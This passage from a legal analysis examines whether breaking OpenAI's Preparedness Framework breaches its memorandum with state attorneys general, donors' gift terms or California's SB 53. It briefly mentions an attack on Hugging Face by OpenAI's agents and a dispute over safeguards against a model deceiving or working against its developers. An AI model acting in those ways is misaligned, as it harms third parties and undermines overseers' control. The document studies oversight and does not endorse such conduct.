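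Under paragraph 4, OpenAI Group must publish the OpenAI Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Delaware's announcement lists using those principles as part of the commitment, which makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that it promised only to keep the document on its website. Not for Private Gain quoted a lawyer in Jennings's office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But the Charter's principles include technical leadership as well as long-term safety, so they do not settle whether to release a particular model. Not for Private Gain also acknowledged that the Charter's promise to assist a rival close to building AGI would bind the company only if it were in the certificate.

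Paragraph 5 requires the nonprofit's directors to "act in support and furtherance of the Mission" and to act with loyalty and care. By listing the mission separately, the paragraph seems to create something like the disputed duty of obedience. Bonta could argue that directors who failed to stop a harmful release broke this promise even if they honestly believed the release was beneficial. OpenAI has the stronger argument, because the paragraph describes all these duties as owed "in accordance with Delaware law", under which courts defer to informed and honest directors.

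### Safety decisions with a single criterion

Paragraph 8 changes a director's job the most. It is the source of the rule that OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission when deciding "safety and security issues", and not stockholders' financial interests or "any other interest".

Suppose the chief executive tells the board that waiting three months for the safeguard against biological weapons would cost $2 billion in sales. Anthropic's directors could weigh that loss against the danger, but OpenAI Group's directors must ignore it. They can approve the release only for a reason connected to the mission, such as the 2,000 lives that earlier treatments would save. If a director emailed "we can't afford to wait," the message would be unremarkable at an ordinary PBC, but at OpenAI Group it would be evidence that the director had considered the lost sales, which the certificate forbids.

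The rule may also weaken the directors' legal protection. The safe harbor in Delaware's PBC law covers decisions that involve balancing the three interests, and directors who may consider only one criterion are arguably not balancing anything. The business judgment rule would still protect them. No court is known to have decided whether the safe harbor applies to such decisions, or whether a certificate can replace the statutory balancing for some decisions. The memorandum relies on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which lets a certificate change how a board exercises its powers.

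Money can still influence these decisions indirectly. A director could argue that the $2 billion would pay for safety research and therefore serve the mission. If a court accepted that argument without evidence of how the company would spend the money, the rule would exclude very little.

The nonprofit also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares, that takes effect if OpenAI Group's shares rise at least tenfold in value within 15 years. Not for Private Gain worried that this could make the nonprofit favour speed. It also noted that stockholders can remove up to a third of OpenAI Group's directors in any 12 months by a two-thirds vote. If every share carried one vote and the nonprofit opposed the removal with its 26%, the removal would need about 90% of the other votes. The nonprofit would then choose the replacements, so investors would struggle to punish a cautious board this way.

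The memorandum does not define "safety and security issues", but the term includes everything that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) decides, so it covers a release under the committee's review. Whether it covers other decisions is less clear. For example, spending a fifth of the company's computing power on monitoring is a safety measure, but managers could present it as a budget question. Not for Private Gain criticized the rule for not expressly covering lobbying. If a decision falls outside the rule, the directors return to ordinary balancing and may consider profit, so a dispute could depend on how the company classified the decision.

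### The Safety and Security Committee's powers

Under paragraph 9, the SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit and keeps the powers that the board gave it in September 2024. The nonprofit and OpenAI Group must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can't use a power to halt releases if nobody tells it about them, but a company that needs approval has to ask first.

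However, the approval right must be "consistent with current practice", meaning practice before the restructuring, and outsiders do not know what that practice was. OpenAI has not published the contract or the board's written consent. It must give Bonta's office the contract and any material amendments, so the office can check the terms.

Paragraph 11 lets the SSC require safeguards or halt a release, even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The nonprofit must tell Bonta's office in advance about any material change to the committee's authority. Paragraph 10 entitles the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, to attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and see the information its directors regularly receive. If the board received a report about the missing safeguard, Kolter should receive it too.

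These paragraphs give the committee power but do not specify when it must use that power. In the example, the SSC could learn that the safeguard was missing, consider only the mission and still approve the release. Bonta would then have to show that the committee's members had breached their duties as directors of a charity.

Kolter testified about the committee's work in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), the SSC had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. Its requests for more information had delayed other models, and Kolter said that nobody had pushed back. This is the best public evidence that the committee is more than a formality. But the group noted that details of when and why the committee acted are missing, so both formal requests could predate the memorandum. It is also unclear what would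 happen if managers refused a request.

### Reports, meetings and notice

Paragraph 17 requires OpenAI Group to publish, at least once a year, a report that demonstrates "its progress toward its mission". Delaware law requires only a report to stockholders every two years. The memorandum does not specify what the public report must contain, so OpenAI could also leave out of this report that a safeguard was missing. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain in its first report what it counts as a safety issue, when the SSC had used its powers and how the committee learned of safety incidents.

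Under paragraph 18, members of a nonprofit board committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior company managers must be available to meet it every quarter. OpenAI must also provide timely information about its operations and its progress towards the mission. That information would arguably include a serious breach of the Preparedness Framework, although the paragraph does not mention breaches.

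Paragraph 19 requires 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to any of the following:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group
- a change to OpenAI Group's mission
- a material reduction in the nonprofit's special voting rights
- a move of either organisation's headquarters out of California.

Bonta cannot veto these changes under the memorandum, but he has three weeks to review them and go to court. He can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, and the three weeks do not begin until the notice is complete. The list of changes that require notice does not include weakening the Preparedness Framework or releasing a dangerous model. OpenAI could therefore delete a safeguard requirement and release the model the next day without giving notice under this paragraph, though it would still need any approval that the SSC's contract requires.

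### Whether a framework breach breaks the memorandum

OpenAI has a strong argument that breaking the Preparedness Framework does not break the memorandum. None of the 28 paragraphs names the framework, and paragraph 25 states that the document contains all the agreed terms. The framework had been public for six months, so Bonta's lawyers could have asked OpenAI to promise to follow it. They asked for notice of changes to the SSC's authority but not of changes to the framework. Paragraph 11 also ranks the SSC's judgement above the risk thresholds, which suggests that the real safeguard is the SSC rather than the framework.

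Bonta could rely on the same paragraph. A negotiated power to halt a release that the thresholds permit makes most sense if OpenAI already treats the thresholds as a minimum, not as rules it can ignore. Bonta also relied on documents from OpenAI when he agreed to the restructuring. If OpenAI used the framework in them to explain how it decides on releases, he could argue that he had bargained for a company that followed it. Those documents are not public, so outsiders cannot judge how strong this argument is.

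The bare claim that any framework breach breaks the memorandum would probably fail, because the parties could easily have written that rule and did not. The facts of a particular breach could still matter:

| What happens | Does it break the framework? | Does it break the memorandum? |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive releases the model without the safeguard and never asks the SSC | Yes | Probably, because the company bypassed the committee's approval right |
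| OpenAI Group's directors approve the same release to meet a sales target | Yes | Probably, if the nonprofit's directors know the reason and do nothing |
| The SSC approves the same release after considering only the mission | Yes | Probably not |
| The safeguard is in place, but managers ignore the SSC's order to halt the release | No | Almost certainly |

The sales target is a harder case than it looks because paragraph 8, read literally, promises only that the certificate "contains a provision" about the mission, and it does contain one. OpenAI could argue that directors who ignore the provision breach the certificate, not the memorandum. A California court would probably reject such a narrow reading, because state law implies a duty in every contract not to deprive the other side of what it bargained for. Bonta would still have to connect the directors' conduct to the nonprofit, which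 made the promise.

The framework would help him most as evidence. OpenAI can hardly describe a model's release as a purely commercial matter when its own framework requires the missing safeguard before release.

### What California could ask a court to order

Paragraph 24 of the memorandum sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and both sides have accepted that court's authority. Bonta therefore does not have to sue in Delaware, although the judge would apply Delaware law to the directors' duties. The memorandum sets no fines, and California would struggle to prove that a breach had cost it money. Bonta would therefore mainly want court orders that change OpenAI's conduct.

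Before a release, the attorney general could ask the court to block it until the Safety and Security Committee had made a decision. If the model was already available on OpenAI's computers, he could ask the court to suspend access while the committee reviewed it. A judge would be more willing to order the committee to decide than to tell it what to decide. Since OpenAI Group is not a party, the order might have to direct the nonprofit to enforce its contract with the company or remove directors who refused to comply. An order to publish an overdue report would be much easier to obtain because the judge would not have to assess how dangerous a model is.

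Under paragraph 27, the memorandum can end only if both parties agree in writing, so a new OpenAI board cannot repeal it as it could a safety policy, and a future attorney general cannot cancel it alone. But paragraph 22 makes Bonta's promise not to object depend on OpenAI having withheld no material facts. If he proved that OpenAI had hidden a material fact, he could argue that the promise no longer bound him and challenge the restructuring. Undoing the restructuring would be extremely disruptive now that investors hold shares in the new company, so he would be more likely to use the threat to negotiate stronger terms.

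Members of the public have no enforcement role in the memorandum, but several groups have urged the attorneys general to act.

### The first year

In May 2026, EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, charitable and civic groups, asked Bonta to revisit the deal. One of its members said evidence from Musk's trial increasingly suggested that OpenAI had withheld important facts from Bonta, which, if true, could release him from his promise. The coalition wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of whether its governance prevented conflicts of interest. Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that the coalition later asked him to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chip company Cerebras. Chief executive Sam Altman and two other OpenAI leaders held shares in Cerebras, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*,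 a critical review of the deal's first year. These complaints concern money and conflicts of interest, so Bonta could reopen the deal over them without deciding anything about a safety framework.

In September, Not For Private Gain assessed OpenAI's compliance with the 20 commitments. The group had opposed the restructuring, and its ratings are an advocate's opinion based on public information. It rated five commitments "compliant" and eight "presumed compliant", often because outsiders could not check compliance. It rated three "potentially noncompliant": the mission-only rule, the resources the company must give the nonprofit, and the independence of the company's board.

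The group based its doubts about the mission-only rule largely on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The attack is good evidence that OpenAI's controls failed. But the rule governs what directors may consider, and a board that thinks only about the mission can still supervise badly. To show a breach, a critic would need evidence that the directors made a safety decision for commercial reasons. The review acknowledged that the SSC's role in the events before the attack was unknown.

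The doubts about resources are more persuasive. The SSC's members are part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so his answer does not prove that the nonprofit had given up its oversight role. Under paragraph 13, the nonprofit's board has the final say if the two organisations disagree about what resources it reasonably needs, so the nonprofit's directors share the responsibility if the SSC lacks staff.

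The review also criticised the Preparedness Framework as out of date. OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year, but the April 2025 version did not mention that the SSC now belongs to the nonprofit or that the committee can halt releases. A company can review a document without changing it, so the old text does not prove a breach. But an employee who consulted only the framework would not learn about the committee's most important power, which is to halt releases.

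OpenAI filled one gap on 9 September by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as the second nonprofit-only director that paragraph 14 required within a year. The *OpenAI Report Card* accepted that this met the requirement but noted that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sat on both boards. California's text refers to a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025. Delaware's version omits that word, so the appointment clearly satisfies it.

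The annual report is a bigger problem. The first anniversary of the restructuring passed in late October 2026, but OpenAI is not known to have published the report by early December. OpenAI might argue that "at least annually" means once in each calendar year, which would give it until the end of December. If it misses that date too, Bonta would have a much simpler case than one about whether a release benefited humanity.

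Both attorneys general promised to keep watching OpenAI when they approved the deal. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), Bonta said the concessions he had secured would ensure that "safety will be prioritized". Not for Private Gain quotes Jennings as saying her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". She is not known to have taken any public step since then to enforce Delaware's conditions.

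Bonta sued the nonprofit and OpenAI Group in November 2026. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes claims about unfair competition and public nuisance, not the memorandum. Six days after suing, he wrote that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. Proof that OpenAI Group's directors had made that choice would also be evidence that they broke the mission-only rule.

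## Safety pledges as conditions on donors' gifts

OpenAI's nonprofit made promises to donors long before it made any to the attorneys general. If it raised money by promising to develop AI safely, a donor could argue that the promise became a condition of the gift. The argument appeals to critics because a charity's board can change its own policy but usually not the terms of a gift.

### How a gift becomes restricted

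Most donations are unrestricted. When someone gives a hospital $100 without conditions, its directors may spend the money on anything within the hospital's purposes, including a new roof. But if the donor gives the $100 for leukaemia research and the hospital accepts it on those terms, the hospital may not spend it on the roof.

Large donors usually put such a restriction in a written gift agreement. Without one, a court has to find the terms elsewhere. Almost every American state, including California and Delaware, has adopted a version of the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act (2006), a model law on how charities manage their funds. Under the act, the terms come from the "gift instrument". This is the record or records, "including an institutional solicitation", under which the charity receives or holds the property. An email or web page that asks for donations could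 therefore form part of the terms.

Under the act's official comment, only written terms bind the charity, and a document counts only if the donor and the charity both knew, or should have known, its terms when the donor gave the money. To be released from a restriction, a charity needs the donor's written consent or, in most cases, a court's permission.

California has a broader rule for charitable fundraising. Under section 17510.8 of its Business and Professions Code, a charity that accepts a contribution holds it in a charitable trust and must use it "for the declared charitable purposes for which they are sought". The donor does not need a signed agreement, because the charity's appeal can declare the purpose. But a charity that asks for general support has declared only its general purposes, so section 17510.8 then adds little to its existing duty under its certificate of incorporation.

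### When a safety pledge would restrict a gift

No statute explains when a public safety pledge restricts a donation. Under the rules above, a donor would probably have to show that:

- the pledge was specific enough for a court to tell whether the charity had kept it
- the charity made the pledge before the donor gave the money
- the pledge was part of the charity's request for money or of the agreed terms
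- the pledge concerned how the charity would use the money.

Parts of a safety framework are usually specific enough to be a condition on a gift, but they cover when a company may release a model, not how a charity will spend a donation. So donors who gave the OpenAI Foundation money for safety research could complain if it spent the money on something else, but not if OpenAI Group released a model without a required safeguard.

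A careful donor could avoid this problem with a written agreement. For example, the Foundation could agree to return any unspent money if OpenAI released a model without the safeguards required by the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework. Breaking the framework would then trigger a duty to repay the donor, but the repayment would not take the model off the market.

### The Red Cross and the Mormon church

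The wording of an appeal mattered a great deal after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The American Red Cross raised more than $500 million for a new Liberty Fund, and many donors believed all of it would go to the victims and their families. The Red Cross planned to keep more than $200 million for other purposes, such as a larger blood reserve and preparations for future attacks. These were within its mission, so it could have spent general donations on them, but it had raised this money in response to a particular disaster.

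Members of Congress criticised the plan at a hearing that November, and New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, threatened legal action. The Red Cross soon promised to spend the whole fund on people affected by the attacks. No court ruled on the dispute, so it set no legal precedent, and bad publicity may have influenced the Red Cross as much as the law did. The donors' complaint was also unusually simple because the fund had its own name and an obvious group of beneficiaries, both of which an appeal to support "safe AI" would lack.

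James Huntsman, a former member of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, was less successful when he sued to recover millions of dollars in tithes, the share of income that members give to the church. In 2003, the church's president said that tithes would not pay for a commercial development in Salt Lake City. The church later spent about $1.4 billion on it, using earnings from reserves that included tithes.

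In *Huntsman v. Corporation of the President of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled for the church. The majority held that no reasonable jury could find that the church had misrepresented where the money came from. The church's president had said in the same speech that earnings from the church's reserves would help pay for the project, and the church had previously explained that the reserves included tithes.

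Huntsman claimed fraud, not breach of a gift restriction, so the court did not decide what section 17510.8 requires. But a court would probably read an AI safety pledge the same way, together with its qualifications. A donor who relied on OpenAI's promise of safeguards would also have to address the clause that lets OpenAI relax them if a rival releases a dangerous system.

### Comparing the dates of gifts and promises

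Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's largest early donors, gave about $38 million between 2016 and 14 September 2020, according to the January 2026 ruling in *Musk v. Altman*, published by FindLaw. This included quarterly payments of $5 million in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million for office rent. He gave just under $10 million of the total after leaving the board in February 2018, all of it for rent.

| OpenAI's promise | Is it specific about safety? | Musk's later gifts | Did OpenAI use it to seek his money? |
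|---|---|---|---|
| Founding documents, 2015 | Only in general terms | All $38 million | Probably |
| Emails about staying a nonprofit, September 2017 | No | Mostly rent | Arguably |
| OpenAI Charter, April 2018 | Only in general terms | Less than $10 million, for rent | No known evidence |
| Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | Yes | None | No |

The Preparedness Framework is the only specific safety promise in the table. OpenAI published it more than three years after Musk's last payment, so it cannot have been a condition of any of his gifts.

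Musk made some of the rent payments after the OpenAI Charter came out, but he had been paying the rent since September 2016. He would have to show that OpenAI used the Charter to persuade him to continue. Even then, OpenAI could reply that it spent the money on offices, as he intended.

The emails of September 2017 are better evidence of a condition because Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless it made a "firm commitment" to remain a nonprofit. Sam Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. But the exchange concerned OpenAI's legal form, not the safeguards it would put on its models.

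Other early donors would have the same timing problem. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, before either the Charter or the framework existed, and described the grant as general support.

A donation made now could pass the timing test. But the OpenAI Foundation has little need to ask the public for money, since its stake in the company was worth about $200 billion at the time of the trial.

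### Why investors and customers are not donors

Microsoft's funding of OpenAI's business was an investment, not a gift, because Microsoft received rights to possible profits in return. OpenAI's advice to investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation" did not change that. In 2019, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion for rights to as much as $20 billion of the profits. In January 2023, it agreed to invest another $10 billion for rights to receive an amount initially capped at $60 billion.

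Customers are not donors either, because they pay for a service. Subscribers might have a claim under consumer law if OpenAI lied to them about a safeguard, but their fees would not become charitable gifts. Anthropic is not a charity, so people who buy its shares or use its models cannot use restricted-gift law against it.

An investor may still be liable for helping a charity betray its donors. Musk accused Microsoft of this, and in January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers allowed the claim to go to trial. The evidence included a 2018 email in which Microsoft's chief technology officer doubted that OpenAI's big donors had funded an open project so that OpenAI could build a closed, for-profit business. Musk had to prove that Microsoft actually knew of the wrongdoing, not just that it should have been suspicious.

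### Whether a donor can sue

Under the traditional American rule, a donor to a charity loses the right to control the money, and only the attorney general can enforce the gift's terms. Connecticut's Supreme Court applied this rule in *Carl J. Herzog Foundation v. University of Bridgeport* (1997). The foundation had given the university about $250,000 for scholarships in medical fields, and the university later closed its nursing school. The court held that the foundation could not sue because it had not reserved a right to do so.

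California law is more favorable to donors. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the state's Supreme Court allowed people with a "special interest" in a charitable trust, as well as the attorney general, to sue. The case was about trustees, but the court suggested that donors who had directed how their gifts should be used also had an interest.

In *L.B. Research and Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), a California appeals court let a donor sue over a professorship it had funded in heart and chest surgery. The donor complained that UCLA had not appointed anyone with the required qualifications. The gift was to go to another medical school if UCLA failed to meet the terms, so the restriction was much clearer than a general promise to develop AI safely.

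OpenAI argued that Musk had no right to sue. It relied on the second edition of the Restatement of Trusts, which excludes a trust's creator from the list of people who can enforce the trust. Gonzalez Rogers followed the third edition, which includes the creator, and ruled that Musk could sue if his gifts had created a trust.

OpenAI also pointed out that Musk had given much of the money through donor-advised funds. These are charitable accounts in which the donor gives up ownership of the money, takes an immediate tax deduction and later recommends which charities should receive it. Gonzalez Rogers held that using them did not remove his right to sue. She reasoned that a large share of charitable gifts would otherwise become much harder to enforce.

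Her ruling helps large donors who give through intermediaries, but a federal trial judge's decision does not bind California's state courts. Donors in other states may still face the older rule. Philanthropy Roundtable, a donor advocacy group, is promoting a model bill that would let donors sue, as it explained in *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy*.

Even in California, a donor who can sue must prove that the gift was restricted. Someone who gave for OpenAI's general purposes could not use this rule to challenge every release they considered unsafe.

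### Musk's claims and the rulings before trial

Musk sued in August 2024. He claimed that Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the nonprofit had breached a charitable trust by turning an open, nonprofit project into a closed, for-profit business. He also claimed unjust enrichment, meaning that they had unfairly kept benefits from his gifts. Neither claim depended on a breach of the Preparedness Framework.

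In March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's planned restructuring while the case continued. Courthouse News reported that Musk had no contract or gift document, only emails. She did not accept OpenAI's argument that there was no evidence of conditions, but she thought the emails were too weak to justify an immediate order. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she wrote that whether a charitable trust existed was a "toss-up".

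The judge considered that question a toss-up, which was not enough for her to stop the restructuring, but she offered Musk an early trial on it. She agreed with him that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a business causes "significant and irreparable harm", Local News Matters reported.

In January 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to decide the claims without a trial. It challenged Musk's right to sue and argued that he had only supported its general mission, which would not create a charitable trust.

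Gonzalez Rogers left for trial the question of whether Musk gave on the condition that OpenAI stay nonprofit and open source. But she rejected the idea that a donor must ask for something beyond the charity's existing mission. A gift to a hospital for medical research can create a trust even though the hospital already does research. By the same reasoning, a gift expressly made for safe AI development could create a trust even at a charity already committed to safety. The donor would still need evidence of that specific purpose.

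Musk's fraud claims also survived at this stage, although the jury did not later consider them. In November 2017, after Brockman and Altman told Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, Brockman wrote in his private notes that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". He added that if they became a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie".

A promise can be fraudulent if the person making it never intends to keep it. A donor misled about safety could use this rule even if the gift was unrestricted, but would have to prove that the charity was lying when it made the promise and that the donor relied on it. A charity that honestly changed its mind and revised its safety policy years later would not have committed fraud.

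### What the jury had to decide

At the three-week trial in April and May 2026, Gonzalez Rogers told the jurors that a donation can create a charitable trust if it is for a specific purpose, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. Her example, quoted in Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans*, was a gift to a hospital for research "on a particular disease", as opposed to a gift to the hospital generally.

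By then, Musk was describing his purpose as the safe, open-source development of AI for humanity's benefit and not for anyone's financial gain. This description made safety part of the alleged trust, but it included no test that a model had to pass or safeguard that it needed before release. The open-source condition could even have required OpenAI to publish a dangerous model.

Sarah Eddy, one of OpenAI's lawyers, told the jury that Musk's money came with no strings attached, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI CEO* (2026). In her closing argument, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, she mocked the idea that the strings were "strong enough to last forever". This was a good argument, because a donor who wants to control a charity's conduct for decades can be expected to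 put the terms in writing.

The defendants also argued that OpenAI had spent Musk's donations years earlier, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. That would be a serious problem for a donor who complained about a new model, because it is hard to describe a release in 2026 as a misuse of money that paid the rent in 2018. The donor would have to argue that the gift helped create technology that OpenAI still owned. An expert for Musk tried to make this kind of link by attributing $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, as Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported.

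OpenAI also cited the Foundation's $200 billion stake as proof that the charity had gained from the business. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, replied that a bank robber who takes $1 million can't defend himself by saying he left $100 million behind. Molo was right that a charity's wealth does not excuse the misuse of a restricted gift, but he still had to prove that the gift was restricted.

If Musk had proved that a trust existed, he would also have had to show that OpenAI breached it. He relied mainly on the 2023 deal with Microsoft, which gave Microsoft valuable rights to OpenAI's technology and a larger share of its profits. The jury heard some testimony about safety, but a verdict for Musk on the Microsoft deal would not have established that releasing a model without a required safeguard breaches a trust created by a donor's gift.

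### The verdict and the appeal

Before considering the trust, the jurors had to decide whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to bring the charitable trust claim and two to bring the unjust enrichment claim. Each period started when he knew, or should have known, that he had a claim. Because he sued on 5 August 2024, the trust claim was late if he could have brought it before 5 August 2021.

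OpenAI pointed out that it had created its for-profit business in 2019. In September 2020, Musk had written publicly that Microsoft had essentially "captured" OpenAI. Musk answered that the earlier deals had not troubled him and that he discovered the breach only after the 2023 deal, which removed the limits on investors' profits.

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury unanimously found that both claims were filed too late. According to Chakraborty in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, under the verdict form the jurors then had to skip the remaining questions, including whether anyone had breached a trust. The verdict was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected it. She accepted it the same day, saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding, and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

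OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict "substantive" and not technical. It was a real defeat for Musk, because even a valid claim fails if the plaintiff brings it too late. But neither the jury nor the judge decided whether his gifts had created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had broken one. The verdict therefore does not show whether OpenAI kept its promises to donors.

The time limit could also affect a future case about safety. A donor who complained about a dangerous release in 2026 would not be late merely because the gift was old, because time would normally run from when the donor could have discovered the breach. But developers publish changes to their safety frameworks, so a donor who waited four years to sue over such a change would struggle to explain the delay.

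Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and when Musk knew enough to sue is largely a question of fact. Even if he won, the Ninth Circuit could send the case back for the lower court to decide the trust question.

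No appeals court is known to have ruled on the case by early December 2026. The Ninth Circuit appeal described in International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) concerns a separate lawsuit, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. Gonzalez Rogers had set aside the competition claims in Musk's original lawsuit for a possible second trial (Swift, 2026), but those claims would not decide whether his donations were restricted.

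## When breaking the framework also breaks the law

A statute can make a safety framework binding, though a charity's purpose and its donors' terms rarely do. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. This gives critics an indirect way to challenge a company's directors. If breaking the framework is illegal and the directors knowingly allow it, they act in bad faith, and a court no longer defers to their judgement. Critics then do not have to prove that the release was bad for humanity.

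### What California's SB 53 requires

California's legislature first tried a stricter approach. In 2024 it passed SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed the narrower SB 53 in September 2025. While SB 53 was before the legislature, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in *SB 53* (2025) that the bill set no particular standard for a developer's safety plan and relied on transparency instead.

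The main duties apply to a company that has used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It must publish a framework that explains how it tests for and reduces catastrophic risks, and it must comply with that framework. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One example is the risk that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

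Only California's attorney general can seek a penalty, which can be up to $1 million for each violation. Violations include breaking the framework and making a materially false or misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, unless the company made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

These penalties are small for a company of OpenAI's size. If waiting three months to add a missing safeguard would cost the company $2 billion in sales, a $1 million penalty is 0.05% of the sales it would gain by releasing the model now. The statute does not specify whether an unsafe release is one violation or, for example, a new violation every day the model stays online.

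SB 53 also lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that properly removed the safeguard requirement before the release would not be breaking its framework. The committee wanted yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them, so the attorney general depends heavily on companies' own reports and on employees who come forward.

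The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation. Large developers must let them report anonymously inside the company, and must share those reports with the directors at least once a quarter. Directors who have received such a report can't easily claim that they didn't know about the reported violation.

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the US Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. Its penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations.

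### OpenAI's two documents

The critic also has to show that the company broke the framework it wrote to comply with the law. For OpenAI, that is the narrower of its two frameworks, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which it wrote to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain found that this framework leaves out the Preparedness Framework's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level. It also applies largely to released models, whereas the Preparedness Framework covers models used internally as well. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document, so breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy does not automatically violate SB 53.

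OpenAI could therefore argue that the Preparedness Framework is still voluntary. A critic could reply that SB 53 defines a framework as a developer's documented protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The Preparedness Framework fits that definition whatever OpenAI calls it. OpenAI's argument seems slightly stronger, because the law requires a developer to publish and follow a framework, not to treat every safety document as one. No court appears to have decided the point.

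SB 53's rule against misleading statements may matter more here. If OpenAI told the public that it followed the Preparedness Framework while knowingly releasing a model without a safeguard the framework required, the statement could break that rule even if the framework was voluntary.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The best-known accusation under SB 53 concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026, before it published the newer framework. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that the Preparedness Framework then required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model deceiving its developers or working against them. The group said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards and had therefore broken California law.

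OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, Fortune reported. It considered the safeguards necessary only if a model with High cyber abilities could also work on its own for long periods. From its tests and the judgment of its Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, and it said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

OpenAI can benefit from the ambiguity of a rule it wrote itself, which is uncomfortable. But even if The Midas Project read the framework correctly, the dispute would be a poor basis for accusing the directors of bad faith. Delaware law lets directors rely in good faith on reports from the company's staff and experts. Directors who accepted the advisory group's reading might have allowed a violation, but not knowingly.

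### Directors who knowingly break the law

Delaware allows corporations to pursue only lawful business, and its courts enforce this limit through directors' duty of loyalty. *In re Massey Energy* (2011) concerned a coal company whose Upper Big Branch mine had exploded the year before, killing 29 miners. Stockholders accused the directors of letting managers flout safety laws for profit. The judge, Leo Strine, thought their claim was plausible. He wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers" and that a director cannot be loyal to a company while knowingly causing it to seek profit by breaking the law.

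Under this rule, directors may not choose to violate SB 53 because the penalty is small compared with the gain, even if the penalty is $1 million and the gain is $2 billion. They could accept a $1 million loss for that gain in an ordinary business decision that broke no law.

Directors who break the law to save lives could still be acting in bad faith. In the earlier example, the directors believe that an immediate release will save 2,000 people, and they could argue that the Massey rule doesn't apply to them because it concerns profit. But in *In re Walt Disney* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court gave an intent to violate the law as an example of bad faith, without limiting it to directors who want money. A court would be reluctant to let directors choose which safety laws to obey, especially when SB 53 lets them change the framework openly.

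The critic has to prove that the directors knew the release was illegal. Proving that they knew the safeguard was missing isn't enough, because they may have believed that the framework allowed an exception. A written warning from the company's lawyers would be strong evidence. A plausible legal opinion that the release complied would usually protect the directors, even if a court later rejected it.

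If the directors acted in bad faith, they would lose both the business judgment rule's protection and the usual exemption from damages. The safe harbor for directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) would probably not help them either, because it does not permit them to break the law.

Still, directors can breach their duty of loyalty without breaching the company's public purpose. If they knowingly violated SB 53, they could be liable even if the release benefited humanity. A trivial violation, such as a deliberately late report, would be almost no evidence that the company had abandoned its purpose.

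### Directors who fail to monitor

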